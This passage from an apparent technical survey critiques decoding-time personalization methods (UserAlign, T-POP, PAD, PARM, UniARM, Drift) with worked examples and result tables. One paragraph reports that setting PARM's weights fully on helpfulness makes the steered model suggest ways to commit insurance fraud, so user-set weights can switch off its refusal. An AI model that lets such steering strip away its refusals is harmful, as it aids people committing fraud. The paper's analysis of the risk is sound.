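Suppose the system starts with the curry as its favourite, since the user hasn't made any choices yet. The challenger is the mild chicken, because it differs most from the curry. The user picks the curry, which removes all weight vectors whose two entries add up to less than zero. The spicy chicken and the soup could now beat the curry by equal amounts. Suppose the system shows the spicy chicken and the user picks it, which removes every positive weight on "plant-based". No remaining weights put another dish ahead of the spicy chicken, so $B$ is zero and the system stops after two comparisons.

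We still don't know whether the user cares about meat almost as much as spice or hardly at all. PReF would keep showing comparisons to find out, because the answer could matter for another prompt, even though it makes no difference for these four dishes.

#### Noisy answers

The rule for removing weights assumes that users never make mistakes. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the user in the example would pick the curry over the spicy chicken 35% of the time. That one choice would remove all the weights that put the chicken first, so the system could never return the chicken. Pădurean and colleagues defend the assumption by arguing that people usually have clear and stable preferences during a short session about one task. If contradictory choices leave no weights, UserAlign falls back on the single best-fitting vector. No challenger can beat the favourite under that vector, so $B$ is zero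 and the questions end, even though the contradictions show that the user's answers are unreliable.

A more cautious version allows for noise. It keeps every weight vector whose loss, the negative log-probability of the user's choices, is within a margin $\beta$ of the best fit. Pădurean and colleagues prove that this version returns an answer within $\epsilon$ of the best one with a chosen probability, which they set to 95%. But with strict thresholds, it reached their limit of 199 comparisons without finishing, because the margin was still too large to rule out any weight vector. With 64 features, the formula gives a margin of about 1,059 after 199 comparisons, while no permitted vector can have a loss above 607. The practical version is fast because it drops the noise model, but it loses the guarantee as a result.

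#### Results

The table shows how often UserAlign's final answer beat the model's answer at zero temperature, where it always takes the most probable token. The threshold $\epsilon$ was zero, and GPT-4o-mini simulated users with short written personas. The last column shows results for the same features with weights fitted to random pairs.

| Task | Candidates | Comparisons, average | UserAlign | Random pairs |
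|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food | 20 | 19.1 | 98.7% | 90.0% after 20 |
| Travel | 20 | 20.7 | 100% | 85.3% after 20 |
| Questions from a preference dataset | 20 | 21.1 | 96.3% | 81.6% after 20 |
| Images | 40 | 49.3 | 94.7% | 84.0% after 50 |

Choosing the pairs works clearly better than drawing them at random, but random selection is a weak baseline. If the user never errs, a simple knockout that compares the current winner with the next answer can find the best of 20 answers in 19 comparisons, without any features or weights. UserAlign needs no fewer comparisons than this when $\epsilon$ is zero, and for images it needs more than the 39 that a knockout takes.

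UserAlign can save comparisons by stopping early. With $\epsilon=0.5$ it needed 11.4 comparisons on the food task and still won every time. With a pool of 1,000 answers, its win rate was 86.7% after five comparisons, 90.7% after ten and 96.7% after 20. Even there, a knockout among a few random answers might do as well. If the zero-temperature answer were no better or worse than a random one from the pool, the best of six answers, found in five comparisons, would beat it 86% of the time. The figure would be 92% for the best of 11, found in ten comparisons, and 95% for the best of 21, found in 20. Pădurean and colleagues didn't test this, so it isn't clear how much the fitted weights contribute.

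When crowdworkers followed their own tastes in food, UserAlign won 85.8% of the time after ten comparisons, against 76.7% for random pairs. For images, the figures were 82.4% and 79.2% after 20 comparisons. Each figure has a standard error of three to four points, so the advantage for food is suggestive and the one for images could easily be chance. The gaps were wider when participants played an assigned persona (89.2% against 78.3% for food), perhaps because a written persona leads to more consistent choices.

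### T-POP: learning while writing

*T-POP* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, ICML 2026) gathers comparisons from the user's own prompts instead of asking separate questions. For each prompt, the system writes two answers token by token. The *greedy answer* follows the current estimate of what the user likes, while the *exploratory answer* also favours text whose reward is uncertain. The user picks one, and the system updates its estimate before the next prompt.

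A small neural network $r$ with one hidden layer of 1,024 units computes the estimate from an embedding of the text so far. The method uses no preference weights and no named or shared dimensions. Each user gets a separate network, which starts with no information about other people's preferences.

At each position, the candidates are the 40 most probable next tokens for either answer. Let $s_1$ be the greedy answer so far, with the prompt, and $s_2$ the exploratory one. The greedy answer continues with the token

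$$a_1=\arg\max_a\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_1)+\omega\,r(s_1,a),$$

and the exploratory answer with

$$a_2=\arg\max_a\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s_2)+\omega\,r(s_2,a)+\omega\nu\,u(a),$$

$$u(a)=\sqrt{g^{\top}V^{-1}g},\qquad g=\nabla r(s_2,a)-\nabla r(s_1,a_1).$$

The guidance strength $\omega$ is 1 and the exploration parameter $\nu$ is 0.5. These formulas add the reward to the probability, whereas the exact solution for a frozen model adds it to the logarithm of the probability. The gradient $\nabla r$ measures how the reward changes with each of the network's parameters. The matrix $V$ starts as $\lambda I$, and each pair of finished answers adds $gg^{\top}$ to it. The bonus $u(a)$ is therefore high when the rewards of the two texts depend on the network's parameters in a way that earlier pairs haven't covered. If the reward were a weighted sum of the scores in $\phi$, its gradient would be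 $\phi$, and the bonus would match PReF's uncertainty apart from the factors $\sigma'$.

For example, consider the first word of each answer. Suppose "Briefly" has a probability of 0.3 and a reward of 0.5, and "Imagine" has a probability of 0.2 and a reward of 0.4. The greedy answer starts with "Briefly", which scores 0.8 (0.3 + 0.5), while "Imagine" scores 0.6. For the exploratory answer, "Briefly" gets no bonus, because the two texts would be the same. If "Imagine" has an uncertainty of 0.9, it gets a bonus of 0.45, which raises its score to 1.05, so the exploratory answer starts with "Imagine".

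After each choice, the system retrains the network on all the user's choices so far, using the Bradley-Terry loss with an L2 penalty. Retraining can run in the background while the old network handles the next prompt. The user compares only finished answers, so the network, like a classical RLHF reward model, never learns to score the unfinished answers it is given at every token.

T-POP also keeps only the diagonal of $V$, a common simplification because the full matrix would be enormous. This can lose what made PReF's questions efficient. In the example with ten pairs that differed by (1, −1), conciseness and formality have the same diagonal entry, so a bonus based on the diagonal is as large for another such pair as for the untried combination (1, 1).

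#### Results by number of choices

GPT-4o played the user, with instructions to pick the answer that better fitted one named attribute, such as "concise", regardless of the answers' general quality. The table gives scores from ArmoRM, an existing reward model, for the "concise" attribute with Llama-3.1-8B as the frozen model.

| Method | Choices from the user | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen model alone | 0 | 0.39 |
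| Preference stated in the prompt | 0 | 0.44 |
| Amulet | 0 | 0.67 |
| T-POP | 5 | 0.56 |
| T-POP | 10 | 0.63 |
| T-POP | 20 | 0.64 |
| T-POP | after convergence | 0.66 |

Most of T-POP's improvement comes in the first ten choices. In longer runs, its scores peaked between 40 and 60 choices and then levelled off or fell slightly, which Qu and colleagues attribute to overfitting. Amulet, another method for steering a frozen model, takes the user's preference as text, so T-POP works from less direct information. Across three frozen models and four attributes, T-POP's scores still averaged 14.7% higher than Amulet's, though the two nearly tied on Llama.

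The bonus seems to matter. After 20 choices, T-POP scored 0.64 with it, 0.57 when the second answer came from high-temperature sampling instead, and 0.51 when the second answer was a random sample from the frozen model.

Qu and colleagues also reversed some of GPT-4o's choices to imitate human error. Reversing 30% of them lowered the score only from 0.656 to 0.649, which they present as evidence of robustness. But when they reversed half, leaving practically no information about the preference in the choices, the score was still 0.610, against 0.451 with an untrained network. Even with 90% reversed, it was 0.493. A method that learned only from the user's choices should have lost nearly all its advantage over the untrained network at 50%, but this one kept about three quarters of it, so something else must be raising the score. For instance, training on arbitrary choices might still produce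 a reward that favours short or simple text. Until someone finds the cause, the curve of score against number of choices can't be used to show how much the method learns about the user.

#### What the regret guarantees assume

Qu and colleagues support the design with two theorems, taken from earlier work, about *regret*, the total reward a system loses by not giving the best answers from the start. In both, regret grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds $T$, so the average loss per round shrinks towards zero.

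The theorem for neural networks requires the user's true reward to have a bounded norm in a particular space of functions, which roughly means that it's smooth in the way a very wide network is. Nobody has checked this for a person's taste in text. The theorem also treats each answer as one complete option, but T-POP writes by committing to one token at a time, without comparing complete answers or going back.

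The other theorem does cover token-by-token generation, but it assumes a linear reward, and T-POP's reward network is nonlinear. It also assumes "diminishing distance with more commons", meaning that two texts become closer in value as the same tokens are added to both. This is plausible for openings like "In short," and "To sum up,", but it fails for "Take" and "Never take" when both are followed by "these two medicines together".

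Even if the assumptions held, the second bound would be too loose to be useful here. It grows with $L\sqrt T$, where $L$ is the maximum answer length, 128 tokens in these experiments. If each round added at most 1 to the regret and the hidden constants were also 1, the bound would be tighter than the trivial bound of $T$ only after 16,384 rounds. The theorems may have usefully guided the form of the bonus, but the support for T-POP comes from its experiments.

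### What the user has to put up with

The methods ask for very different kinds of patience. Consider someone who will ask 30 questions.

| Method | Comparisons | When they come | What carries over to the next prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PReF | 15 | Before the first question | The weights |
| UserAlign, stopped after 5 | 150 | Before every answer | Nothing |
| T-POP | 30 | With every answer | The reward network |

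PReF's questionnaire is short, but the volunteers in its study judged answers to test-set prompts, not to their own questions. A new user might well give up before getting any benefit. UserAlign's comparisons are all about something the user wants at that moment. Five comparisons may be worth making for a speech or a picture, but hardly for a quick factual question, and Pădurean and colleagues suggest reusing earlier choices. For 20 one-sentence dinner ideas, showing the whole list would probably be quicker.

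T-POP fits most naturally into a conversation, because the user gets an answer to their own question every time. But the user also gets a second, exploratory answer that the system has deliberately made less suited to their known tastes. T-POP took 23 seconds per prompt in the experiments, about twice as long as Amulet. The operator can freeze the network at any point and show only the greedy answer from then on, but the method has no rule for when to do so. GPT-4o was instructed to disregard general quality, so the experiments don't show how people would react to the exploratory answers.

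Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, make this cost part of the objective. They use *strong regret*, which charges the system for both answers on the screen:

$$\text{regret}=2U(y^*)-U(y_1)-U(y_2).$$

Here $U$ is the answer's value to the user and $y^*$ is the best available answer. Suppose three answers are worth 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3. Showing the best two gives a regret of 0.1, the minimum if the user must always see two different answers. Showing the best and the worst gives a regret of 0.6, even if that pair would reveal more about the user's preferences. A system that finds the right answer after 20 bad pairs does poorly by this measure, whereas the win rates for UserAlign count only the end result. Strong regret may be too harsh, because someone who sees a good answer next to a bad one still gets the good answer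 and loses only some reading time.

Learning from other users can reduce the burden on each new one. CODuel, a method from Puech and colleagues, chooses between six teaching styles for a tutor, each defined by a system prompt. It begins with no data, learns from completed sessions which combinations of preferences are common, and starts each new student from that distribution. In sessions of 24 questions, with language models playing students from written profiles, it removed 44% to 48% of the avoidable regret that random pairs would have caused. This reduction was a little over half of that achieved by fixed weights chosen with hindsight for each student.

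How much exploration is worthwhile also depends on how many more prompts the user will send. If an exploratory answer scores 0.3 lower than the best available answer, and the user's choice improves every later answer by 0.02, it takes 15 more prompts to make up the loss. A user with only three questions left should get the best answer the system can give.

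## Token-level reward models that take the user's preference as input

To steer token by token, a system that knows a user's weights still needs a reward for unfinished text. PAD and PARM use reward models that score each token. Both also take the user's preference as input, PAD as a written description and PARM as a list of numbers, so one reward model can serve all users.

### Scoring an answer before it is finished

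Suppose a reward model has learned from complete answers to score short ones as concise, and the frozen model has so far written "Vaccines work by". The reward model may score this fragment as very concise because it is shorter than any complete answer, whether two sentences or five paragraphs follow. The system needs to predict the finished answer's score, and a reward model doesn't learn to do that from comparisons of finished answers.

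Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *PARM*, describe two ways earlier methods scored candidate tokens. Some score the unfinished text as it is, which Lin and colleagues say is often inaccurate, although they don't measure this. Others complete the answer for every candidate token and score the complete versions, which is slow. With ten candidates per step, a 128-token answer would require generating about 81,000 extra tokens.

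The log-ratio reward scores each token without needing any completions. It is still trained on finished answers, and the loss depends only on each answer's total score. But the token scores come from probabilities that must add up to one at every position, so there is only one way to divide the total among the tokens.

For example, suppose the frozen model starts 20% of its answers with "In short," and 80% with "Historically,". Answers with the first opening have a reward of 1, and the rest have a reward of 0. With $\beta=1$, the ideal model uses the two openings about 40% and 60% of the time. The log-ratios are 0.70 for "In short," and −0.30 for "Historically,", so they differ by 1, the full difference in reward. Later tokens get zero because they can't change the reward. This division of the reward among tokens is exact only if the reward model's totals are right for every possible answer.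 A real reward model learns from a small sample of answers, so the accuracy of its token scores depends on how well it generalizes.

### PAD: a written preference becomes a token's reward

PAD computes a token's reward in four steps.

1. The user describes a preference, such as "expert and comprehensive", and the system places it before the question.
2. A language model with eight billion parameters, the *backbone*, reads the text. A small added layer, the *head*, turns the backbone's representation of the preference into a weight vector $w_p$.
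3. For each candidate token $a$, the backbone supplies features $\phi(s,a)=\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$, where $\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}$ comes from a copy of the backbone before training.
4. The token's reward is $w_p\cdot\phi(s,a)$, which the system combines with the frozen model's log-probability.

Suppose there are only two features, conciseness and depth. "In short," scores (0.8, −0.2) and "Immunologically," scores (−0.1, 0.9). With the pupil's weights of (1, 0.2), the rewards are 0.76 and 0.08. With the immunologist's weights of (0.2, 1), they are −0.04 and 0.88.

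The loss is the Bradley-Terry loss with this reward summed over each response:

$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(w_p\cdot\left(\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^+\mid s_t^+)}-\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\hat\pi_\theta(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}{\hat\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t^-\mid s_t^-)}\right)\right)\right].$$

The plus sign marks the preferred response and the minus sign the other one. Chen and colleagues minimize this loss in two stages. They first set every weight to one and train the backbone, then freeze it and train only the head. Their data contain about 225,000 examples from three sources and cover helpfulness, harmlessness, humour and HelpSteer2's five dimensions. The preferences are synthetic descriptions attached to scored responses, so the head learns what a description means on average rather than what any particular person likes.

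Chen and colleagues don't explain how the log-ratio becomes a vector that matches the head's 4,096-entry output. An ordinary language model gives each token one probability, so its log-ratio is a single number. If the log-ratio stayed a single number, the head could only strengthen, weaken or reverse one reward.

The first stage also doesn't train the features to represent different preferences. Every weight is one, so the loss depends only on the sum of the features. A token with features (3, 1) gets the same reward as one with features (1, 3), so the loss doesn't push one feature towards conciseness and the other towards depth, and the head has to use the features that result.

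Opposed preferences make the first stage even harder. Suppose the same short answer is preferred when the description is "concise" and rejected when it is "verbose". If the backbone doesn't receive the description, the two examples cancel, as they would in ordinary RLHF. The training prompts contain the description, so the backbone probably does receive it. In that case, the features already depend on the preference, and the weights may contribute little. Running PAD with the weights fixed at one would show how much the head adds, but Chen and colleagues don't report this test.

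### Successor features and new preferences

Chen and colleagues argue that PAD can also serve preferences that were absent from its training data. They rely on *successor features*, which Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, developed for agents whose goals change while their environment stays the same. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule for choosing actions, which for a language model means its next-token probabilities. The successor features of a token are the total features that the policy collects on average from that token to the end of the answer:

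$$\psi^\pi(s_t,a_t)=\mathbb E_\pi\left[\sum_{i=t}^{T}\phi(s_i,a_i)\right],\qquad Q_w^\pi(s_t,a_t)=w\cdot\psi^\pi(s_t,a_t).$$

$Q$ is the total future reward, and it is linear in the weights because each token's reward is. If answers that open with "In short," average 2.5 on conciseness and 1.2 on depth, then $Q$ for that opening is 2.74 with the pupil's weights and 1.7 with the immunologist's. For a new user, we only need to multiply the same averages by that user's weights and add the results.

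This evaluates a policy but doesn't find the best one for new weights. Barreto and colleagues therefore store the best policy for each task they train on. Given new weights, they compute how much each possible action would be worth if each stored policy took over afterwards, then choose the action with the highest value. They call this *generalized policy improvement*. Apart from approximation errors, it does at least as well as every stored policy, and its distance from the optimum has a limit:

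$$Q_w^*(s,a)-Q_w^\pi(s,a)\le\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\min_j\|w-w_j\|+\epsilon\right).$$

Here $w_j$ are the trained weights, $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector, and $\epsilon$ is the largest error in the stored values. The discount factor $\gamma < 1$ makes later rewards count for less. The possible loss grows with the distance to the nearest trained task. In a simulated building where the value of objects kept changing, the method collected more than twice the average reward of an earlier technique for reusing policies.

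PAD's version of the bound is $T\,\phi_{\max}\min_j\|w-w_j\|$, where $T$ is the maximum answer length. It has no $\epsilon$, so it assumes the reward model has learned the values perfectly. It also lacks the factor of 2, apparently because the proof uses the new weights for the new user's reward but the old weights for the old policy's reward. This bounds the change in the best achievable reward, which can be much smaller than the reward the new user loses by using the old policy.

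Suppose a joke scores 1, a serious remark scores −1, the trained weight is −0.01 and the new user's weight is 0.1. The best achievable reward rises from 0.01 to 0.1, a change of only 0.09. But if the new user gets the serious remark that suited the trained weight, the reward is −0.1 instead of 0.1, a loss of 0.2.

Even PAD's tighter bound is too loose to be reassuring. With 128 tokens, $\phi_{\max}=1$ and a distance of 0.1, the bound allows a loss of 12.8. At $\beta=1$, a reward difference of that size changes the odds between two answers by a factor of about 360,000.

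A bigger problem is that PAD doesn't use the theorem's procedure, which stores a separate policy for each trained preference and takes the maximum over the policies' values. PAD uses one backbone to supply the features for everyone, so the theorem doesn't guarantee anything about PAD as built.

### Different weights need different policies

Chen and colleagues correctly derive $Q=w\cdot\psi$ for a fixed policy, the base language model. They then use the same formula for the optimal policy, with a single $\psi^*$ for every preference. That second step is wrong because the optimal policy changes with the weights.

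The three vaccine answers show why. On conciseness and depth, A scores (3, 1), B (1, 4) and C (2.4, 2.8). The best reward is 3, from A, for someone who cares only about conciseness, and 4, from B, for someone who cares only about depth. A single $\psi^*$ would have to be (3, 4) to give both values, but no answer is both as concise as A and as deep as B. For weights of (0.5, 0.5), this $\psi^*$ predicts a reward of 3.5, while the best answer, C, earns 2.6.

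Alegre, Bazzan and da Silva (2022), in *Optimistic Linear Support and Successor Features as a Basis for Optimal Policy Transfer*, write the optimal value for rewards without a KL penalty as $\max_\pi w\cdot\psi^\pi$. As the weights change along one direction, each policy's value traces a straight line. The optimal value is the maximum of these lines, so its slope changes wherever a different policy becomes optimal.

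The KL charge smooths these bends into a curve:

$$V^*(w)=\beta\log\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\left(\frac{w\cdot\phi(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

With the earlier probabilities for A, B and C (50%, 20% and 30%), a linear formula that is exact for the two users who care about only one objective overestimates the value at (0.5, 0.5) by 0.90 without a KL penalty, 0.42 with $\beta=1$ and 0.12 with $\beta=4$. The formula becomes more accurate as the steering weakens, because different users' policies then stay closer to the frozen model.

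PAD's derivation also assumes that a weighted sum of log-probabilities is itself a log-probability. Suppose one model gives "antibodies" a 90% chance and "doctors" a 10% chance as the next word, and another model gives the reverse. With weights of 0.5, the weighted sum is log 0.3 for each word. The two values of 0.3 add up to 0.6, so we have to divide them by 0.6 to get probabilities. This doesn't affect the choice between the two words, but it can affect the choice between whole answers because the divisor differs from one position to the next.

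For example, suppose two openings look equally good. After the first, the two models assign the same probabilities to the rest of the answer. After the second, their probabilities for one word differ as they did for "antibodies" and "doctors". Combining the models' probabilities for whole answers would favour the first opening by 62.5% to 37.5%, because every answer with the second opening contains a word to which one model assigns a low probability. Renormalizing at each token would instead choose each opening half the time. The divisors also don't cancel in PAD's loss, because it compares two responses that pass through different positions.

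The argument still holds for a fixed policy, where the linear formula is exact. A reward model that forecast the features of the frozen model's own continuations could therefore serve every user with only a change of weights. Always choosing the token with the highest forecast reward would do at least as well as the frozen model on average reward, though it might not be optimal. For optimal policies, the formula is a reasonable approximation when the user's weights are close to the trained weights or the steering is weak.

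Storing more policies could restore the guarantee. Alegre and colleagues prove that generalized policy improvement is optimal for any weights if the stored set contains a best policy for every possible weight vector. For a language model, this might mean fine-tuning a separate model for each stored policy, which decoding-time methods try to avoid.

None of this helps if the user's reward isn't a weighted sum. *Successor Feature Representations* (2021) notes that the error grows with the distance between the true reward and its best linear approximation. Its example of a nonlinear reward is a preference for a particular amount of a feature, which is the kind of preference PAL's ideal points represent.

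### PAD's results

Chen and colleagues used a fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as the frozen model and limited its answers to 128 tokens. GPT-4 compared the steered answers with the frozen model's own. One set of prompts came from HelpSteer2 and the other from P-Soups, an earlier personalization project. The goal was to make answers helpful, harmless or humorous, one quality at a time or all three at once. The table gives average win rates, including those for plain prompting, which only states the preference in the prompt, and MetaAligner, which trains a second model to correct the first model's answers.

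| Prompts | Qualities at once | PAD | Plain prompting | MetaAligner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups | One | 84% | 78% | 77% |
| P-Soups | Three | 78% | 76% | 71% |
| HelpSteer2 | One | 80% | 75% | 73% |
| HelpSteer2 | Three | 69% | 60% | 72% |

PAD did best when it had to satisfy one preference at a time. With three, MetaAligner beat it on HelpSteer2, and a method that merges separately trained models reached 81% on P-Soups. The averages also hide large differences between the qualities when all three are required at once:

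| Prompts and method | Helpful | Harmless | Humorous |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-Soups, PAD | 63% | 87% | 83% |
| P-Soups, plain prompting | 70% | 87% | 71% |
| HelpSteer2, PAD | 43% | 77% | 88% |
| HelpSteer2, plain prompting | 51% | 82% | 47% |

PAD's advantage over prompting on HelpSteer2 comes entirely from humour. It did worse than prompting on the other two qualities, including helpfulness, so an operator who cares mostly about helpfulness would have done better with a prompt. GPT-4 judged PAD's answers more helpful than the frozen model's only 43% of the time.

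Three open-source reward models also scored the P-Soups answers, and PAD raised their average score from 0.32 to 1.28 when targeting one quality at a time. Chen and colleagues labelled most of PAD's training data with a scoring procedure from the same project that produced these reward models. The labels and the test scores may therefore come from the same scorer, which would favour PAD over plain prompting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models sometimes disagree with GPT-4.

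#### New preferences and new frozen models

To test transfer, Chen and colleagues asked for answers that were expert or preliminary, informative or concise, and creative or factual, which gives eight combinations. With GPT-4 as the judge, PAD beat both prompting and MetaAligner on all eight. However, its training data already covered complexity, verbosity and correctness, which are close to "expert", "concise" and "factual". "Creative" is probably the only quality that was substantially new. The experiment also didn't measure how far the new weights were from the trained ones, so we can't tell from it whether errors grow with distance, as the theorem suggests.

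PAD's reward model also worked with other frozen models, without retraining. GPT-4 rated the steered answers better 79% of the time for Gemma-2B, 75% for Mistral-7B, 79% for Llama-2-7B and 85% for the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3-8B. An operator could therefore replace the frozen model and keep the reward model. But different models divide text into different tokens, so the system may have to convert each candidate before scoring it. The improvements were uneven. With Llama-2, the reward model for humour scored PAD's answers lower than the unsteered ones (1.08 versus 1.38), although GPT-4 rated PAD's answers funnier 56% of the time.

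### PARM: weights that change the reward model

PARM, by Lin and colleagues, takes a numeric preference vector $\alpha$ with non-negative entries that add up to one. It builds on GenARM, an earlier method that trains a separate language model for each quality and uses its token log-probabilities as rewards. GenARM sums these rewards using the user's weights, so three qualities require running three reward models at every token. PARM replaces them with one reward model whose parameters depend on $\alpha$.

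Changing billions of parameters for each user would be impractical. PARM instead uses a form of *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters of a model fixed and adds a small trainable correction. For an original parameter matrix $\theta_0$, the adapted one is

$$\theta(\alpha)=\theta_0+s\left(B_1W_1A_1+B_2W_2(\alpha)A_2\right).$$

The $B$ and $A$ matrices are long and thin, and $s$ is a scaling factor. The first correction is the same for all preferences. In the second correction, a linear layer computes the small matrix $W_2$ from $\alpha$. With Lin and colleagues' settings, $W_2$ is a 4×4 matrix, so switching users changes only 16 numbers for each adapted matrix. If the user's preference weights shift from (1, 0) to (0.7, 0.3), these numbers move 30% of the way to their values for (0, 1).

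Lin and colleagues prove that, with $B$ and $A$ fixed, adding a middle matrix $W$ gives the correction more freedom than ordinary LoRA. For any one preference, though, training could absorb $W$ into $B$, which would give an ordinary LoRA correction. The middle matrix is useful because changing $\alpha$ can give the reward model many different corrections without retraining.

Each training step draws a random $\alpha$ and minimizes the $\alpha$-weighted sum of the comparison losses for the separate qualities. The corrections pass through many nonlinear layers, so the reward can vary nonlinearly with $\alpha$. PARM can therefore learn a different policy for each preference vector, which a single $\psi^*$ cannot represent.

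A different weakness is that its loss ignores how strong each preference is, as in the earlier example with pooled users. Suppose answer A is more helpful than B by 5 units, and B is more harmless by 1. With equal weights, the weighted reward favours A by 2. But the training data record only that A won on helpfulness and B on harmlessness, so for this pair the helpfulness and harmlessness losses balance when the reward model scores A and B equally.

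#### Results and the 2026 successor

In a safety test, PARM guided Alpaca-7B with 11 preference vectors that ranged from pure helpfulness to pure harmlessness. Two existing reward models scored the answers. The *mean inner product* multiplies each average score by the user's weight for it, adds the results, and averages these sums over the preference vectors. A higher number means better agreement with the weights. PARM scored 2.59 and GenARM 0.80. *Hypervolume*, which measures how wide a range of good trade-offs a method achieves, was 113 for PARM and 99 for GenARM.

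PARM's preference weights changed how the steered model answered a question about committing insurance fraud. With all the weight on helpfulness, the model suggested ways to commit it. With equal weights on helpfulness and harmlessness, it recommended accurate claims and legal advice, and with all the weight on harmlessness, it refused. An operator who lets users set these weights therefore also lets them turn off the refusal.

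The same seven-billion-parameter reward model could guide a frozen model with 65 billion parameters. In another test, with three qualities, a reward model with 1.1 billion parameters guided a frozen model with seven billion. Generating 512 tokens took 39 seconds with PARM and 48 with GenARM. Lin and colleagues say that using one reward model instead of $k$ makes inference $k$ times faster, but that speedup can apply only to the reward computation, since the frozen model still has to run.

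In *UniARM*, Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) argue that PARM may mix up features that belong to different qualities. Their reward model first computes one set of features for everyone, then uses the preference vector to scale and shift them. Each feature $h$ becomes $(1+\gamma)h+\eta$, where $\gamma$ and $\eta$ depend on the preference. The table shows mean inner products from their own tests of all three methods.

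| Method | Safety, 7B frozen model | Safety, 65B frozen model | Three qualities, 13B frozen model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GenARM | 1.78 | 1.99 | 1.07 |
| PARM | 2.75 | 3.52 | 1.21 |
| UniARM | 3.58 | 3.76 | 1.34 |

UniARM does best in every column and on hypervolume. But GenARM's first score is more than twice the 0.80 that Lin and colleagues reported for the same task and frozen model. One known difference is that Xie and colleagues allowed answers of up to 512 tokens, while Lin and colleagues allowed up to 1,024. As a result, PARM's advantage over GenARM falls from 1.79 to 0.97, so small differences between published versions of this benchmark shouldn't carry much weight.

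Some of UniARM's improvement comes from an extra loss. For each pair of responses, Xie and colleagues weight existing reward models' scores by $\alpha$, add them up, and label the response with the higher total as the winner. They present this as a way to make training smoother, but it also restores some of the information about strength that PARM's separate labels lose. In the example with equal weights, the label would favour A. The extra loss raised the first score in the table from 3.23 to 3.58, so most of UniARM's lead over PARM came from the new architecture.

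Other work in 2026 still uses both numeric weights and written preferences as input. *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (2026) uses a separate token-level reward model for each quality and takes numeric weights from the user. *REAR* (2026) takes a written preference and derives a reward by contrasting a model with and without that text in its prompt, much as Drift does with its attribute prompts. It uses the reward to rank candidates, for example in best-of-N.

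### Accepting weights and inferring them

PARM and UniARM follow a given preference vector but don't determine which vector suits a person. PAD computes weights from a description, so the user must still know what to write. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences are often only implicit in their instructions or earlier conversations.

A system could instead infer PARM's vector from the user's choices. The reward isn't linear in $\alpha$, so PReF's logistic regression doesn't apply, and the likelihood of the choices may have several peaks. With two or three qualities, though, the system could try a grid of vectors and keep the one that best predicts the choices. For ten pairwise comparisons and the 11 vectors in the safety test, the reward model would have to compute 220 scores. The inferred vector still couldn't represent a dislike, because PARM is trained only on non-negative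 weights.

PAD's reward is linear in its weights once the features are fixed, so logistic regression would work there, but 20 choices can't determine 4,096 weights. The system could start from the head's weights and penalize departures from them, as with slider settings. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Lin and colleagues test their reward models with weights inferred from choices.

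## Applying the weights to each next token

Once a system has a user's weights and a reward for each candidate token, it has to combine them with the frozen model's own probabilities. Most token-by-token methods use some version of this score:

$$\text{score}(a)=\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)+g\,\big(w_u\cdot\phi(s,a)\big).$$

Here $s$ is the prompt plus the text so far, $a$ is a candidate token and $g$ is the guidance strength. The system usually computes the score only for the $k$ most probable tokens under the frozen model. It then picks the token with the highest score, or converts the scores back into probabilities and samples a token from them.

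Suppose someone asks for help with a letter, and the frozen model's most probable first words are "Sure" and "Certainly". The two reward dimensions are formality and warmth, and $g=1$.

| | "Sure" | "Certainly" |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Log-probability | −0.51 | −1.20 |
| Formality reward | −0.5 | 0.8 |
| Warmth reward | 0.6 | −0.2 |
| Weighted reward for weights (0.8, 0.2) | −0.28 | 0.60 |
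| **Score for weights (0.8, 0.2)** | −0.79 | **−0.60** |
| Weighted reward for weights (0.2, 0.8) | 0.38 | 0.00 |
| **Score for weights (0.2, 0.8)** | **−0.13** | −1.20 |

The user who mostly wants formality gets "Certainly", and the user who mostly wants warmth gets "Sure". The two words score close together for the formal user, who would still get "Sure" 45% of the time if the system drew one of them at random according to their scores. The system then appends the chosen word and repeats the calculation. The frozen model also conditions on that word, so an answer that opens with "Certainly" will probably continue more formally even without further steering.

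PAD follows this rule with $k=10$ and always picks the highest-scoring token. A token outside the top ten can't be chosen, however high its reward, which partly protects against a reward model that overrates strange text. Chen and colleagues found that the number of candidates hardly affected how well the answers matched the preferences. This makes sense because, at $g=1$, a token with a probability of 0.001 would need a weighted reward 6.4 higher than that of "Sure" to outscore it.

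### Drift's version of the rule

Drift gets its token rewards from a small model that reads the same text under several system prompts. It works with *logits*, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Logits equal log-probabilities plus a constant that is the same for every token, so the constant has no effect on the choice. With $h_{\text{LLM}}$ for the frozen model's logits, $h_0$ for the small model's logits under the base prompt and $h_j$ for its logits with the cue for attribute $j$, the steered logits are

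$$h=h_{\text{LLM}}+\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_j w_{u,j}\,(h_j-h_0).$$

Suppose the small model gives the two words these probabilities:

| Prompt | "Sure" | "Certainly" |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 40% | 20% |
| With a cue for formality | 24% | 45% |
| With a cue for warmth | 73% | 16% |

The formality reward for "Certainly" is log(0.45/0.20), or about 0.8, and the other three log-ratios are also close to the rewards in the first example. The rest of the calculation is the same, except that Drift scales the weights to length one, which turns (0.8, 0.2) into (0.97, 0.24). Kim and colleagues set $\beta=0.5$, so the guidance strength is 2. With these settings, "Certainly" has an 81% chance of being chosen over "Sure".

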